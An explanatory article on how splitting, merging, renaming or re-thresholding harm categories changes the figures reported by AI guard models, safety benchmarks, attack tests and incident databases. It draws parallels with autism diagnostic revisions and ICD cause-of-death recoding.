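# How changes in harm categories affect what AI safety tools measure and miss

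## What is a harm taxonomy, and how do AI safety tools use one?

A harm taxonomy is a list of categories into which people or software sort the harmful outputs of AI systems, users' attacks on those systems, and the incidents that follow. Typical categories include hate, self-harm, privacy and indiscriminate weapons, each defined in a sentence or two. Companies, researchers and governments use these lists to train filters, write tests, report scores and count incidents. They also revise them often. Changing a category's definition can change the numbers recorded under it, even if the AI systems behave exactly as before. The same effect has a long record in medicine, where physicians and statisticians have been revising the list of diseases for more than a century.

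### Hazard, harm and risk

Safety engineers distinguish between harm, hazard and risk. ISO/IEC's *Safety aspects* (2014), a guide for people who draft technical standards, defines harm as injury or damage to people's health, or damage to property or the environment. A hazard is a potential source of harm. Risk combines the probability of harm with its severity. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) define hazard and risk in nearly the same way in the *International AI Safety Report*, a scientific assessment that more than 30 countries and international organisations advise on.

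A chatbot might tell a voter to go to the polls on Wednesday when the election is on Tuesday. The false date is the hazard, and the harm occurs if the voter turns up a day late and misses the chance to vote. The risk depends on how many people ask, how many of them act on the answer without checking, and how much a missed vote matters.

The engineering definition of harm fits this case badly, because a voter who misses an election suffers no injury and loses no property. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, can include the case because its framework covers "intangible harm", which has no material or physical effect. One example it gives is a violation of democratic norms. But CSET's definition of "AI harm" also includes potential harm, which is a hazard in the ISO/IEC vocabulary. CSET asks analysts to mark which harms have occurred and which only may occur.

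Other taxonomies use "risk" and "harm" without distinguishing them. In *Risks vs. Harms*, Pownall and Kanayama (2025) point to a Microsoft taxonomy that lists "inadequate fail-safes" as a harm and to a Google DeepMind paper that uses the two words interchangeably. Their own definition of risks, as negative impacts that will occur, leaves out probability. A published count of "AI harms" may therefore cover damage done or things that might cause damage, and a reader has to check which.

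### One false polling date in four tools

Chatbots have made this kind of mistake. PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading* describes a 2024 workshop at Columbia University where participants put voters' questions to five language models. They rated more than half of the responses inaccurate and 40% harmful. Newer models have replaced all five, so the rates describe only older models, but they show that the same set of answers can produce different figures for inaccuracy and harm.

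A guard model is a classifier that labels prompts or responses as safe or unsafe, often with a category. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes one, Llama Guard 4. A chatbot's developer puts a list of categories and the conversation into one prompt. The guard model returns "safe" or "unsafe" and, if unsafe, a second line with the codes of the violated categories. The default list has 14 entries and largely follows the hazard categories of MLCommons, an industry consortium. Entry S13, Elections, covers factually incorrect information about voting, including its "time, place, or manner". Llama Guard 4 should label the Wednesday answer unsafe under S13, provided it has the correct date for comparison.

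The list also affects training, because labelers apply its categories to the training examples. They label the Wednesday answer unsafe if the list has an Elections entry, but may label it safe if it does not. Meta's *Llama Guard 3 8B* reports that, for the previous version, the company gathered additional data to cover new categories. A developer can also edit the list in the prompt without retraining the model. If the developer deletes S13 (Elections), the guard model no longer has a specific category for false polling dates, and only a test would show whether it still flags them under another one. Guard models also use different lists. NVIDIA's *llama-3.1-nemotron-safety-guard-8b-v3*, for example, sorts unsafe content into 23 categories.

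A safety benchmark is a fixed set of test prompts with a rule for scoring the responses. Its harm categories determine how many prompts each subject gets. *AIR-Bench 2024* (2024) has 5,694 prompts for 314 risk categories, an average of about 18 per category. Its taxonomy includes the heading "Deterring Democratic Participation", which is missing from three other benchmarks, including HarmBench. A benchmark without that heading will probably have few or no prompts on the subject, so its score won't show how a model handles it.

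A benchmark can miss the running example even when its taxonomy includes a relevant category. *AIR-Bench 2024* measures whether a model refuses risky requests, so a fitting prompt would be a request for a message that sends voters to the polls on the wrong day. The benchmark does not score factual accuracy, so it would miss a wrong answer to an honest question.

The list of categories also affects a model's overall score. Suppose a benchmark averages ten equally weighted categories, and a model refuses 90% of the risky requests in each of nine categories but only 40% in the election category. Its score is 85%. If the benchmark's makers delete the election category, the same model scores 90%.

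Attack tests measure how well safeguards hold when users try to break them. Bengio and colleagues define jailbreaking as generating and submitting prompts designed to bypass safeguards and make a system produce harmful content. Testers make many attempts, and a scorer judges each result. The scorer consists of a judge model (usually another language model), a rubric that describes what counts as harmful, and a cut-off. The attack success rate is the share of attempts that the scorer judges successful. Suppose testers make 100 attempts to get the chatbot to announce a false polling date. It states the wrong date without any caveat in 30 attempts, gives the wrong date but adds that voters should check with their election office in 20, and refuses in 50. The attack success rate is 30% if the rubric counts only the answers without a caveat as harmful, and 50% if it counts both kinds.

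Incident databases collect events in which an AI system is implicated in harm or near harm, as each database defines them. *False Election Data on Kamala Harris Reportedly Circulated via Grok AI Chatbot*, an entry in the AI Incident Database, is close to the example. In July 2024 Grok, the chatbot on the social network X, reportedly told users that Harris had missed the ballot deadline in nine US states, and secretaries of state from five states asked Elon Musk to fix the chatbot. The database holds two news reports about this and counts them as one incident. Software then filed the incident under "False or misleading information", a category from a taxonomy maintained at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT).

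That taxonomy has no category for elections, so it doesn't directly give a count of election incidents. It does separate cases by intent. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *What are the risks of Artificial Intelligence?*, category 3.1 covers falsehoods that an AI system spreads inadvertently, while deliberate campaigns belong under 4.1, "Disinformation, surveillance, and influence at scale". One false date can therefore count under misinformation or malicious actors. It can't count under both, because each incident in MIT's data gets a single risk domain even though many span several, as Michaels, Saeri and Slattery (2026) acknowledge in *Introducing the AI Risk Navigator*.

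The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects AI incidents and hazards from the news. Its classifications use the word "harm" broadly. OECD's *AI Chatbots Spread Misinformation About European Elections* (2024) treats wrong voting dates from Google, Microsoft and OpenAI chatbots as a direct harm to communities. OECD's *Elon Musk's AI Grok Criticized for Spreading Election Misinformation* (2024) describes the Grok case as "realized harm to the democratic process" because Grok misled users about deadlines. On this reading, giving a false date is a harm even if no voter stays at home because of it. OECD's *AI Chatbots Defy Brazil Election Rules, Spread Misinformation* (2026) also covers chatbots that ranked candidates although Brazil's electoral court had banned voting advice. A ranking of candidates contains no false claim about how to vote, so by itself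 it would fall outside Meta's Elections category.

### Seven kinds of revision

The set of harms that a tool's categories allow it to record is its coverage. People who maintain a taxonomy can alter its coverage, or the numbers it yields, in seven ways:

- Splitting: "Elections" becomes "false voting information" and "political persuasion".
- Lumping: "Elections" and "Defamation" merge into "False information".
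- Adding: a list that had no election category gains one.
- Dropping: the election category disappears, and nothing takes over its cases.
- Changing the threshold: the name stays, but a hedged false date no longer counts.
- Renaming: "Elections" becomes "Civic integrity", with the same contents.
- Changing the unit that is counted: the tally goes from incidents to news reports, or to the models involved.

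Several of these changes have occurred in the documents above. ISO/IEC's 2014 edition replaced the term "harmful event" with "hazardous event". The 2026 *International AI Safety Report* dropped bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright, which the 2025 edition had covered. MIT's taxonomy now has 24 subdomains, while the AI Incident Database still describes it as having 23. The AI Incident Database logged election errors by five models from five developers as one incident with one report. If the unit had been the model, the count would have been five.

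Renaming categories can corrupt a comparison when people match records by label. The version of MIT's taxonomy published in *The AI risk repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026) uses code 4.2 for cyberattacks and weapons and code 4.3 for fraud and scams. The project's website reverses the two codes. An analyst who joined a dataset that uses the paper's codes to one that uses the website's, matching on the code alone, would file scams as weapons development.

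Anyone who revises a taxonomy also has to decide what to do with the labels on old cases. Substitution replaces a case's old label with the new one. Accretion adds the new label and keeps the old one, so the category totals can exceed the number of cases.

### Recall, precision and the other metrics

Suppose a guard model checks 1,000 chatbot answers and flags 120 of them, and human reviewers then decide which answers were truly harmful. Recall is the share of the harmful answers that the guard model flagged. The false positive rate is the share of the harmless answers that it flagged by mistake. Precision is the share of the flagged answers that really were harmful. F1 combines precision and recall in one number, which stays low if either of them is low:

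F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The invented counts below compare two definitions of the election category, using the same 1,000 answers and the same 120 flags from a guard model. The narrow definition covers only false voting information, while the wide one also covers candidate rankings. Fifty of the answers rank candidates, and the guard model happened to flag 10 of them.

| | Narrow definition | Wide definition |
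|---|---|---|
| Harmful, flagged | 80 | 90 |
| Harmful, missed | 20 | 60 |
| Harmless, flagged | 40 | 30 |
| Harmless, passed | 860 | 820 |
| Recall | 80% | 60% |
| False positive rate | 4.4% | 3.5% |
| Precision | 67% | 75% |
| F1 | 0.73 | 0.67 |

Every metric in the table changes, though the guard model's decisions are the same. Recall drops by 20 points because 40 answers that the model had rightly passed count as misses under the wide definition. Precision rises because 10 false alarms become correct flags. A developer who saw only the two F1 scores might conclude that the newer test's score came from a worse model.

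### How many taxonomies there are

No single list dominates, and attempts to combine existing lists have produced very long ones. *AI Risk Categorization Decoded (AIR 2024)* (2024) built the AIR 2024 taxonomy from eight government policies in the European Union, the United States and China and 16 policies from nine AI companies. *AIR-Bench 2024* is based on this taxonomy, which groups 314 specific risk categories into 45 broader ones, then 16, then four.

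The researchers read every line of the policies and grouped related passages by hand. They didn't use language models because they feared the models would invent content. Much of the work was deciding which passages to merge and which to keep separate. OpenAI prohibited tailored legal, medical or financial advice without review by a professional. Google's policy for its Gemma models prohibited the unlicensed practice of professions, and its examples included accounting. The researchers merged what overlapped but kept accounting and government services as separate risk categories, since only the Gemma policy mentioned them. Other coders could have grouped the passages differently and ended up with more or fewer than 314 categories.

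The combined list also reveals gaps in the company documents. The researchers grouped the documents into 13 sets, and only six explicitly discussed the unsafe autonomous operation of systems. But wider coverage is not always better, because some entries, such as "subverting state power", come from Chinese rules that the researchers regard as censorship.

MIT's AI Risk Repository collects existing taxonomies. Its first version, in August 2024, held about 770 categories of risk from 43 frameworks. Three updates followed, and MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Repository Update* (2025) put the total at over 1,700 in December 2025. The same announcement also gives over 1,600 risks from 65 frameworks, which appears to be left over from the previous version. The most recent exact count, from Slattery and colleagues in March 2026, is 1,725 risks from 74 documents. Many of these overlap, so the total reflects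 how much people have written about AI risk better than it reflects how many risks there are.

Slattery and colleagues made the collection searchable by sorting it into the 24 subdomains that the AI Incident Database also draws on. The average framework covers only eight of them, with a range of one to 20. Risks from interactions among AI agents appear in 7% of the frameworks. Frameworks can also use the same word differently. One uses "privacy" to refer to a model leaking personal details from its training data, while another uses it to mean freedom from government surveillance. The team has not run a formal validation study, so it is still unknown whether independent users would sort a new risk into the same subdomain.

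## What happened to disease counts when diagnostic categories were redrawn?

Autism is one of the best-studied diagnoses whose numbers rose while the definition changed. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) identified autism in 1 in 150 eight-year-olds in 2000 (Bandovas, Leal and colleagues, *Broadening risk factor or disease definition as a driver for overdiagnosis*, 2022). By 2022 the rate was 1 in 31 (Castro, Riesgo and Gadia, *Autism spectrum disorder*, 2025). Wider definitions and a more thorough search for cases can both raise the rate, so epidemiologists have tried to measure how much of the increase came from the changes in definition.

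### How the definition changed from 1980 to 2013

US psychiatrists diagnose autism with the *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM), which the American Psychiatric Association publishes. Until 1980, the only DSM entry that fit autistic children was a childhood form of schizophrenia, as Rosen, Lord and Volkmar explain in *The Diagnosis of Autism* (2021). Later editions changed the autism category in different ways.

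| Edition | What changed | Kind of revision |
|---|---|---|
| DSM-III (1980) | "Infantile autism" enters the manual; a child must meet every criterion | Adding |
| DSM-III-R (1987) | The name becomes "autistic disorder"; 8 of 16 criteria are enough | Renaming and threshold change |
| DSM-IV (1994) | Autistic disorder gets a shorter list of criteria; Asperger's disorder and two rarer conditions join it | Threshold change and adding |
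| DSM-5 (2013) | Autistic disorder, Asperger's disorder and related diagnoses become one "autism spectrum disorder" | Lumping |

DSM-IV narrowed the core autism diagnosis but expanded the group of related diagnoses. A field trial with nearly 1,000 cases suggested that the previous edition, DSM-III-R, had been too broad. The editors brought the criteria for autistic disorder closer to the World Health Organization's, which were stricter. They also added Asperger's disorder, for people with good language and no intellectual disability. A chart labelled "autism" can therefore show very different things depending on whether it covers only autistic disorder or the whole group.

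By 2013 few researchers defended the subtypes. Clinicians could not assign them consistently, and a child's subtype did little to predict how the child would fare later. Some rules on treatment and coverage also excluded certain subtypes. The merger was still controversial, because many people with Asperger's disorder regarded the name as part of their identity and others feared losing services.

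### Following individual records in California

Researchers need to follow the same people over time to see whether a revision moves them between categories. King and Bearman did this in *Diagnostic change and the increased prevalence of autism* (2009), using the files of California's Department of Developmental Services, where one client can have several diagnoses at once. They selected 7,003 clients with autism who were born before 1987 and so were at least eight when DSM-IV came out. Clinicians should already have recognised these clients' autism by that age if they met the older criteria.

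Of the 7,003 clients, 631 (9%) had entered the system with intellectual disability as their only diagnosis and were later diagnosed with autism. (The records use the older term "mental retardation".) The autism diagnosis was added to the first one in 95% of these cases (accretion) and replaced it in 5% (substitution).

The timing suggests that the revisions led to more autism diagnoses. Compared with 2005, the odds of gaining a diagnosis were 68% higher in 1994, the year of DSM-IV, and 58% higher in 2000, when a revised text of that edition appeared. They were also 55% to 82% higher in 1998, 2001 and 2002, when California introduced its own guidelines and procedures. In 1995 and 1996 they were about the same as in 2005. The odds were also high in 1999, although there was no revision that year, and King and Bearman attribute this to a lag. They also checked whether changes in the clients could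 explain the diagnoses, but scores for social behaviour and language, which staff updated regularly, had almost no bearing on who gained one.

King and Bearman then estimated what the revisions had done to the whole caseload, including younger clients who had entered the system while the criteria were already changing. For each year, they calculated:

new autism cases due to diagnostic change = people with intellectual disability and no autism diagnosis × share who would qualify under the latest practices × added probability of diagnosis because of the revisions

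They set the share at 8% and summed the results from 1992 to 2005. By this estimate, diagnostic change accounted for 26.4% of the growth in the autism caseload (95% confidence interval 16.25% to 36.48%). The caseload rose from 4,446 to 28,046, so this share is roughly 6,000 people. Later accounts have misreported the result. For example, Neggers (2014), in *Increasing Prevalence, Changes in Diagnostic Criteria, and Nutritional Risk Factors for Autism*, gives the figure as 26.8% and describes it as the increase in prevalence itself.

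The 8% share is an assumption, because nobody can observe how many people with intellectual disability would have qualified for an autism diagnosis. A true share of 5% would lower the estimate to 16.9%, and a share of 10% would raise it to 33.8%.

The figure also covers only one route into one diagnosis. The department did not serve people whose only diagnosis was Asperger's disorder, so the study excludes the most visible expansion of 1994. Other routes probably existed too. King and Bearman cite a study that applied modern criteria to 38 adults with a history of developmental language disorder. Eight met the criteria for autism and four more met the criteria for a milder form. But California re-examines its clients unusually often, which may have produced more new diagnoses than other states would see.

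Total counts would have hidden most of this movement. The number of Californians with a diagnosis of intellectual disability rose from 90,422 to 139,080 over the same period. An analyst who looked for a fall in that number to match the rise in autism would have found none and might have concluded that nobody had changed category.

Counts also depend on whether a record can hold more than one label. In British Columbia, the share of schoolchildren with an autism code rose from 12.3 to 43.1 per 10,000 between 1996 and 2004. Coo, Ouellette-Kuntz and colleagues (2007), in *Trends in Autism Prevalence*, attributed 51.9% of that increase to children switching from another special education code. King and Bearman note that school systems often allow only one diagnosis per child, so a child who gains a label must lose another. Similarly, an AI incident database that allows one category per incident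 would show substitution (a new label replaces the old one) where a database that allows several would show accretion (the new label is added to the old one).

### New criteria and newly counted clinics in Denmark

Denmark changed both its definition of autism and its way of counting cases within two years. In 1994 its psychiatrists moved from the eighth to the tenth edition of the World Health Organization's *International Classification of Diseases* (ICD). The eighth edition had treated autism as a form of schizophrenia, according to The Transmitter's *Rise in autism fueled mainly by diagnostic changes*. In 1995 the national health registers began to include diagnoses from outpatient clinics. Before that they had recorded only diagnoses from hospital admissions, according to Aarhus University's *Altered diagnosis has led to growth in autism*.

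Hansen, Schendel and Parner (2015), in *Explaining the Increase in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorders*, followed all 677,915 children born in Denmark from 1980 to 1991 until the end of 2011. All were born before either change, so the researchers could compare diagnosis rates before and after the changes among children born in the same year. They estimated how much of the rise in reported autism each change could explain.

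| Change taken into account | Share of the rise explained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| New criteria alone | 33% | 0–70% |
| Outpatient diagnoses alone | 42% | 14–69% |
| Both changes | 60% | 33–87% |

The separate shares add up to 75%, more than the 60% for both changes combined, because they overlap. A child with mild symptoms who only visited an outpatient clinic might have needed both changes to appear in the register as autistic. The Transmitter's article treats the outpatient share as a further 42% after the first third, which counts such children twice.

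Citing the 60% as the effect of redefining autism therefore overstates the result. Only the switch to the new ICD changed what counted as autism, and the interval for its contribution runs from 0% to 70%, so the Danish data can't rule out that the new criteria had no effect. The outpatient change altered where the registers' cases came from. An AI incident database could also grow this way if it began collecting reports from a new source, even if its categories stayed the same.

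### Stable intellectual disability in Atlanta

If clinicians had mainly swapped one label for another, intellectual disability should have become rarer as autism became more common. Van Naarden Braun, Christensen and colleagues (2015), in *Trends in the Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder, Cerebral Palsy, Hearing Loss*, looked for such a decline in the school and health records of eight-year-olds in metropolitan Atlanta. They counted a child as intellectually disabled if the child's most recent IQ score was 70 or lower, regardless of any clinician's diagnosis.

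The prevalence of intellectual disability stayed broadly stable, at 10.6 per 1,000 children in 1991 and 13.6 in 2010, with some higher years in between. Autism prevalence rose by 269%, from 4.2 per 1,000 in 1996 to 15.5 in 2010. The rate of children with both conditions roughly doubled between 2000 and 2010, from about 2.5 to 4.9 per 1,000, while the rate with intellectual disability alone showed no significant trend. This pattern fits accretion, in which children receive an autism diagnosis in addition to one of intellectual disability, better than substitution, in which the autism diagnosis replaces the other.

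But the Atlanta evidence against substitution is weaker than it looks. A low IQ score stays in a child's file even if a clinician changes the diagnosis from intellectual disability to autism, so the count would fall only if clinicians also tested fewer children. Van Naarden Braun and colleagues acknowledge this and see possible signs of substitution in one group, Black girls, among whom measured intellectual disability fell as autism rose. The Californian files are better evidence because they show which labels each person gained and lost.

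In Atlanta, among children with known IQ scores, about two-thirds of the rise in autism from 2000 to 2010 occurred in those who scored above 70. These children had no intellectual disability by the study's definition, so the relabelling King and Bearman described, from intellectual disability to autism, can't account for them.

### How much of the rise is still unexplained

King and Bearman's estimate leaves nearly three-quarters of the growth in California's autism cases unexplained. In Denmark, the unexplained share is 40%, with an interval of 13% to 67%. The Danish share is probably smaller because Hansen and colleagues included every route into the register and a major change in data collection, whereas King and Bearman examined only one route.

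An unexplained rise in autism counts is not necessarily a real rise in autism. Parents and teachers became more aware of the condition, and neither study measured awareness directly. A real increase is also possible, but these studies do not show how large it was. King and Bearman think that environmental or genetic factors, or both together, "surely play an important role". Van Naarden Braun and colleagues cite a modelling study of premature birth, low birth weight and several other risks around birth, which found that none of them could have changed the autism rate substantially.

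### The same children under two definitions

Before DSM-5 appeared, some researchers expected it to shrink the autism category sharply. One team applied a draft of the new criteria to old DSM-IV cases and found that nearly 80% of people with Asperger's disorder or a "not otherwise specified" diagnosis might lose their label. Rosen and colleagues caution that this was not a fair test because the old records lacked some of the information the final criteria use.

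The CDC's monitoring network classified the same cases under both the old and new criteria, a method called double coding. According to *Prevalence and Characteristics of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, the network's staff had always copied descriptions of children's behaviour from the records, so reviewers could apply the new criteria to those descriptions. The network could not have done this if it had kept only the final diagnoses.

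*Prevalence of Autism Spectrum Disorder Among Children Aged 8 Years*, the network's report for 2014, gives the results for 4,920 children who met at least one of the two definitions. Of these, 4,236 met both, 422 met only the DSM-IV definition and 262 met only the DSM-5 one. The total was about 4% higher under the old definition. (The next section explains how epidemiologists use such comparability ratios to correct a series.)

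This small difference depended heavily on a transitional rule in DSM-5, under which people with a well-established DSM-IV diagnosis should keep their place in the category. Of the 4,498 children who counted as autistic under DSM-5, 681 qualified only through an existing diagnosis because their records did not document enough of the new behavioural criteria. Without them, the DSM-5 count would have been 18% below the old one. Children born later have no DSM-IV diagnosis to carry over, so the small difference may understate the long-run effect of the new criteria.

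The national average also hid local differences. The DSM-5 count was 14% lower than the old one in Colorado but 5% higher in Arkansas. A national correction factor would have been wrong for both states.

The 2013 merger can't explain much of the later rise in the US figures, because the new definition produced slightly fewer cases than the old one in the network's comparison.

### Missed cases or a lower threshold?

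Many researchers think much of the growth in autism counts came from finding people whom clinicians had overlooked. Neggers describes a survey of 55,266 children in South Korea that put autism prevalence at 2.64%, well above earlier estimates. Two-thirds of the cases were children in mainstream schools who had been neither diagnosed nor treated, so counts drawn from clinics and special schools would have missed them.

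Women and adults with good verbal skills were also easy to miss. *Diagnostic inflation in autism spectrum disorder* (Croce and Fusaro, 2026) criticises the current category at length but still calls the merger of the subtypes a real clinical gain, because it brought in people whose symptoms did not match criteria modelled on men. If this is right, the old counts were too low, and the newer ones are more accurate even though the two are not comparable.

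The developmental psychologist Uta Frith disagrees about the more recent growth. In *Autism spectrum disorder* (Frith, 2026), she argues that clinicians now apply the criteria more loosely, partly because they accept that people can "mask" their symptoms. She reasons that if masking can explain the absence of any visible symptoms, the threshold for diagnosis could in theory fall to zero. She also connects the trend to concept creep, the gradual expansion of harm-related terms, which a later section discusses.

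Frith's evidence includes a change in who receives the diagnosis. In Sweden, the proportion of autism cases with intellectual disability fell from 55.8% in 2001 to 6.7% in 2020. Frith also cites the sex ratio. If clinicians were merely catching up on girls they had missed, more girls should by now be diagnosed early in childhood, but Frith sees no such increase.

A study that Castro and colleagues summarise lends some support to the worry about loose criteria. Specialists used standard tests to re-examine 232 children already diagnosed with autism and confirmed the diagnosis in only 53%. Those who did not meet the criteria were more likely to have other conditions, such as anxiety or language problems. Ordinary clinics and research specialists can therefore disagree about which children have autism, but one sample can't show how common such disagreement is or whether it has grown.

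The most recent large study does not settle the dispute. Sadik, Lundberg and colleagues (2026), in *Changes in the profile of adults diagnosed as autistic since 2010*, used health records covering more than 33 million adults in the UK and Sweden. In the UK, the rate of first diagnoses in adults rose from 0.6 to 6.4 per 10,000 person-years between 2010 and 2023. The share of newly diagnosed adults with a history of anxiety doubled from 29% to 58%, while the share with a history of epilepsy fell from 10% to 4%. Earlier research suggests that autistic traits stayed about as common in the general population.

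Because autistic traits stayed stable, a large real increase in autism is less likely to explain the rise in diagnoses. That stability doesn't show whether clinicians got better at recognising subtle autism or lowered the threshold for diagnosis, since either would add people with milder or less typical symptoms. To separate the two, researchers would need to assess people from different years in the same way and agree on which of them should count as autistic. That agreement depends on what the diagnosis is for, so better records alone can't provide it.

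### When the threshold is a number

A threshold change is easier to measure when the category has a numerical cut-off. In 2017 the American College of Cardiology and the American Heart Association lowered the cut-off for high blood pressure from 140/90 to 130/80 millimetres of mercury. In a 2018 study, Paul Muntner and colleagues applied both definitions to the same national survey data from 2011 to 2014. The new definition raised the share of US adults with high blood pressure from 31.9% to 45.6%, with no change in anyone's actual blood pressure.

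The share of adults for whom the guidelines recommended medication rose much less, from 34.3% to 36.2%, because the guidelines advised most of the newly labeled people to try changes in diet and exercise first. The rise in cases was therefore a poor measure of the rise in drug treatment.

Bandovas and colleagues describe an earlier change, in the late 1990s, when professional societies lowered the cut-off for abnormal total cholesterol from 240 to 200 milligrams per decilitre, which made 42 million more Americans eligible for treatment. They worry about overdiagnosis, the detection of conditions that would never have caused symptoms or harm. But lower cut-offs can also prevent disease if early treatment works, so the number of new cases doesn't show whether a change was wise.

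Widening a diagnostic category also affects comparisons of outcomes. The people it adds are usually healthier than those already in the category, so the average health of patients improves even though no one has become healthier. Epidemiologists call a closely related effect in cancer statistics "stage migration", which the next section explains.

### Who asks for revisions, and what a label brings

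Researchers wanted an autism category in DSM-III partly because the previous edition was of little use for their studies. In the 1970s an advocacy group, the National Society for Autistic Children, proposed a definition that emphasised unusual sensitivity to sights, sounds and other sensations. DSM-III largely left this out, but DSM-5 included it more than 30 years later. Clinicians also pressed for change, and Frith recalls that many considered the early criteria unfair to children on the margins.

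Lawmakers can change diagnostic practice without changing the diagnostic manual. In 2001 California passed a law requiring the Department of Developmental Services to write procedures for diagnosing autism and train people to use them. In King and Bearman's data, the odds of gaining an autism diagnosis were highest in the year the law passed.

A diagnostic label can determine who gets help. The US Congress made autism a separate category in special education law in 1990, and services expanded afterwards. But according to DSM-5 working group material cited by Neggers, people with Asperger's disorder or a "not otherwise specified" diagnosis did not qualify for services in 14 states. Supporters of merging the diagnoses into one expected the change to improve access for these people.

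These benefits can in turn affect the counts. Castro and colleagues point out that families and institutions have a reason to seek a formal diagnosis when public services require one. *Indiscriminate characterization of persons with disabilities* reports that Allen Frances, the psychiatrist who led the work on DSM-IV, lists four causes of the rise in autism: social pressure for access to services, closer attention from doctors and families, the addition of Asperger's disorder, and reduced stigma.

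In 2021 Kazakhstan began to recognise childhood and atypical autism as grounds for disability subsidies, and autism registrations then rose faster, especially in the capital. *Diverging trends in neurodevelopmental disorder diagnoses among children aged below 16 years* reports this pattern but notes that the registry can't follow individual children from year to year. Better access to specialists may explain much of the increase, so the timing doesn't prove that the subsidies caused it.

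Official recognition of autism also attracted researchers. Rosen and colleagues found about 128 papers on autism in a medical database for 1979, just before the diagnosis entered the DSM, and 335 for 1985. They credit DSM-III with much of this growth but don't compare it with the growth of medical publishing in general. Congress later passed the Combating Autism Act of 2006, which authorised nearly $1 billion over five years for research, screening and education.

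Separating these uses can reduce the conflict between them. In *Autism prevalence and the limits of diagnostic expansion*, Guimarães (2026) proposes that services respond to people's needs even when their diagnosis is uncertain, while researchers apply stricter criteria and report subgroups separately. Clinicians would then have less reason to apply a category loosely to get someone help, and researchers would still know whom they were counting.

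### What ends up under "other"

Most classification systems need a residual category for cases that fit nowhere else. The sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examined these categories in *Sorting Things Out* (1999), which uses the ICD as one of its main examples. They saw a legitimate use for entries like "other" and "not elsewhere classified", which record uncertainty that a more precise label would hide. But a hurried doctor filling in a death certificate may also choose "other" to save effort. The total for a residual category therefore includes both unusual cases and ordinary ones that nobody took the time to classify.

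From the start, autism had a residual category for children who resembled those with autism but did not meet the full criteria. DSM-III called it "atypical pervasive developmental disorder", and DSM-III-R renamed it "pervasive developmental disorder not otherwise specified" (PDD-NOS). According to the working group material that Neggers cites, rich white males tended to receive the less stigmatising diagnosis of Asperger's disorder, while poor and non-white males and all females received PDD-NOS or autism. If so, PDD-NOS counts partly reflected how clinicians diagnosed different groups of patients, as well as the patients' symptoms.

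DSM-5 abolished PDD-NOS, but some children still fell just outside the definition of autism. Rosen and colleagues report that more than 90% of children with one of the older diagnoses met the new criteria. They expect most of the others to fall under social communication disorder, a separate diagnosis that DSM-5 introduced, so anyone who counts only autism spectrum disorder will miss them.

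## How do epidemiologists compare counts made under different classifications?

The most direct way to compare two classifications is to apply both to the same cases, as the CDC's autism network did with its 4,920 children. Some national statistics offices do this with death certificates when a new edition of the ICD appears. This double coding, which statisticians also call bridge coding, shows how much each count changes when only the classification is different. Epidemiologists use other methods for averages within a category, such as cancer survival by stage, and for tests that misclassify some people.

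### Coding the same deaths twice

The United States began classifying deaths under ICD-10 instead of ICD-9 in 1999. ICD-10 had about 8,000 categories for causes of death, up from about 5,000 in ICD-9, and it changed some of the rules for choosing among them. A doctor may list several conditions on a death certificate, such as a stroke and the pneumonia it led to. The main statistics count each death once, under its underlying cause, which is the disease or injury that started the chain of events leading to death. Software picks this cause by following international rules, and people code the certificates that the software rejects.

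The National Center for Health Statistics (NCHS), part of the CDC, had already coded the deaths of 1996 under ICD-9, so it coded them again under ICD-10. Anderson, Miniño and colleagues (2001), in *Comparability of Cause of Death Between ICD–9 and ICD–10*, report preliminary results for 1,852,671 deaths, 80% of the year's total. For each cause they calculated a comparability ratio:

comparability ratio = deaths under the new classification / deaths under the old classification

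The table shows some of their counts and ratios. The last column has the final ratios, from CDC's *Comparability ratio*.

| Cause of death | ICD-9 count | ICD-10 count | Preliminary ratio | Final ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alzheimer's disease | 19,121 | 29,707 | 1.55 | 1.58 |
| Nephritis and related kidney diseases | 20,242 | 24,939 | 1.23 | 1.26 |
| Suicide | 18,422 | 18,352 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
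| Influenza and pneumonia | 72,371 | 50,526 | 0.70 | 0.70 |

The count of Alzheimer's deaths rose because ICD-10 lowered the threshold for attributing a death to the disease. ICD-9 required a definite diagnosis, and coders filed phrases such as "Alzheimer's dementia" under presenile dementia. Under ICD-10, any mention of Alzheimer's was enough. About 95% of the added deaths came from the presenile dementia category.

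The count of pneumonia deaths fell for a different reason. Each death can have only one underlying cause, and ICD-10 changed the rule for choosing it. ICD-10 treats pneumonia as a consequence of many more conditions than ICD-9 did, so a certificate that lists both a stroke and pneumonia is now more likely to count as a stroke death, even though the doctor's diagnosis is the same.

These shifts also changed the ranking of the leading causes of death. For the same 1996 deaths, Alzheimer's disease ranked outside the top ten under ICD-9 and eighth under ICD-10, while chronic liver disease dropped out of the top ten.

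A category can have a ratio of 1.00 even if deaths moved in and out of it, as long as the numbers balanced. Kidney cancer had 9,521 deaths under both editions, but the published standard error implies that roughly 220 deaths moved out and another 220 moved in. Finding out which deaths moved requires the individual records or a table of old codes against new ones.

Analysts also have to match the categories before they divide one count by the other. Miniño and Anderson, in *Documentation for the Public Use Multiple Cause of Death File on Comparability*, give the example of "Accidents and adverse effects", a single category in the list that NCHS used with ICD-9. The newer list separates accidents from the adverse effects of medical care. Dividing the new count for accidents by the old combined count would give too low a ratio, because the missing adverse effects would look like a change in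 how coders classify accidents. NCHS avoided this with a crosswalk that assigned ICD-9 codes to every category in the new list.

### Correcting a trend

Suppose coders assign 200 deaths to a disease under the old classification and, using the same records, 230 under the new one. The comparability ratio is 230 / 200 = 1.15. The following year the office uses only the new classification and counts 253 deaths. Coders would have counted roughly 253 / 1.15 = 220 under the old classification, so deaths rose by about 10%. Comparing 253 directly with 200 would give a rise of 26.5%, because it would include the effect of the new classification.

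NCHS makes the same correction in the other direction, by multiplying the old count by the ratio. The US recorded 91,871 deaths from influenza and pneumonia in 1998 and 63,686 in 1999, an apparent fall of 30.7%. Anderson and colleagues multiplied the 1998 count by 0.6982, which gave 64,144 and reduced the fall to 0.7%.

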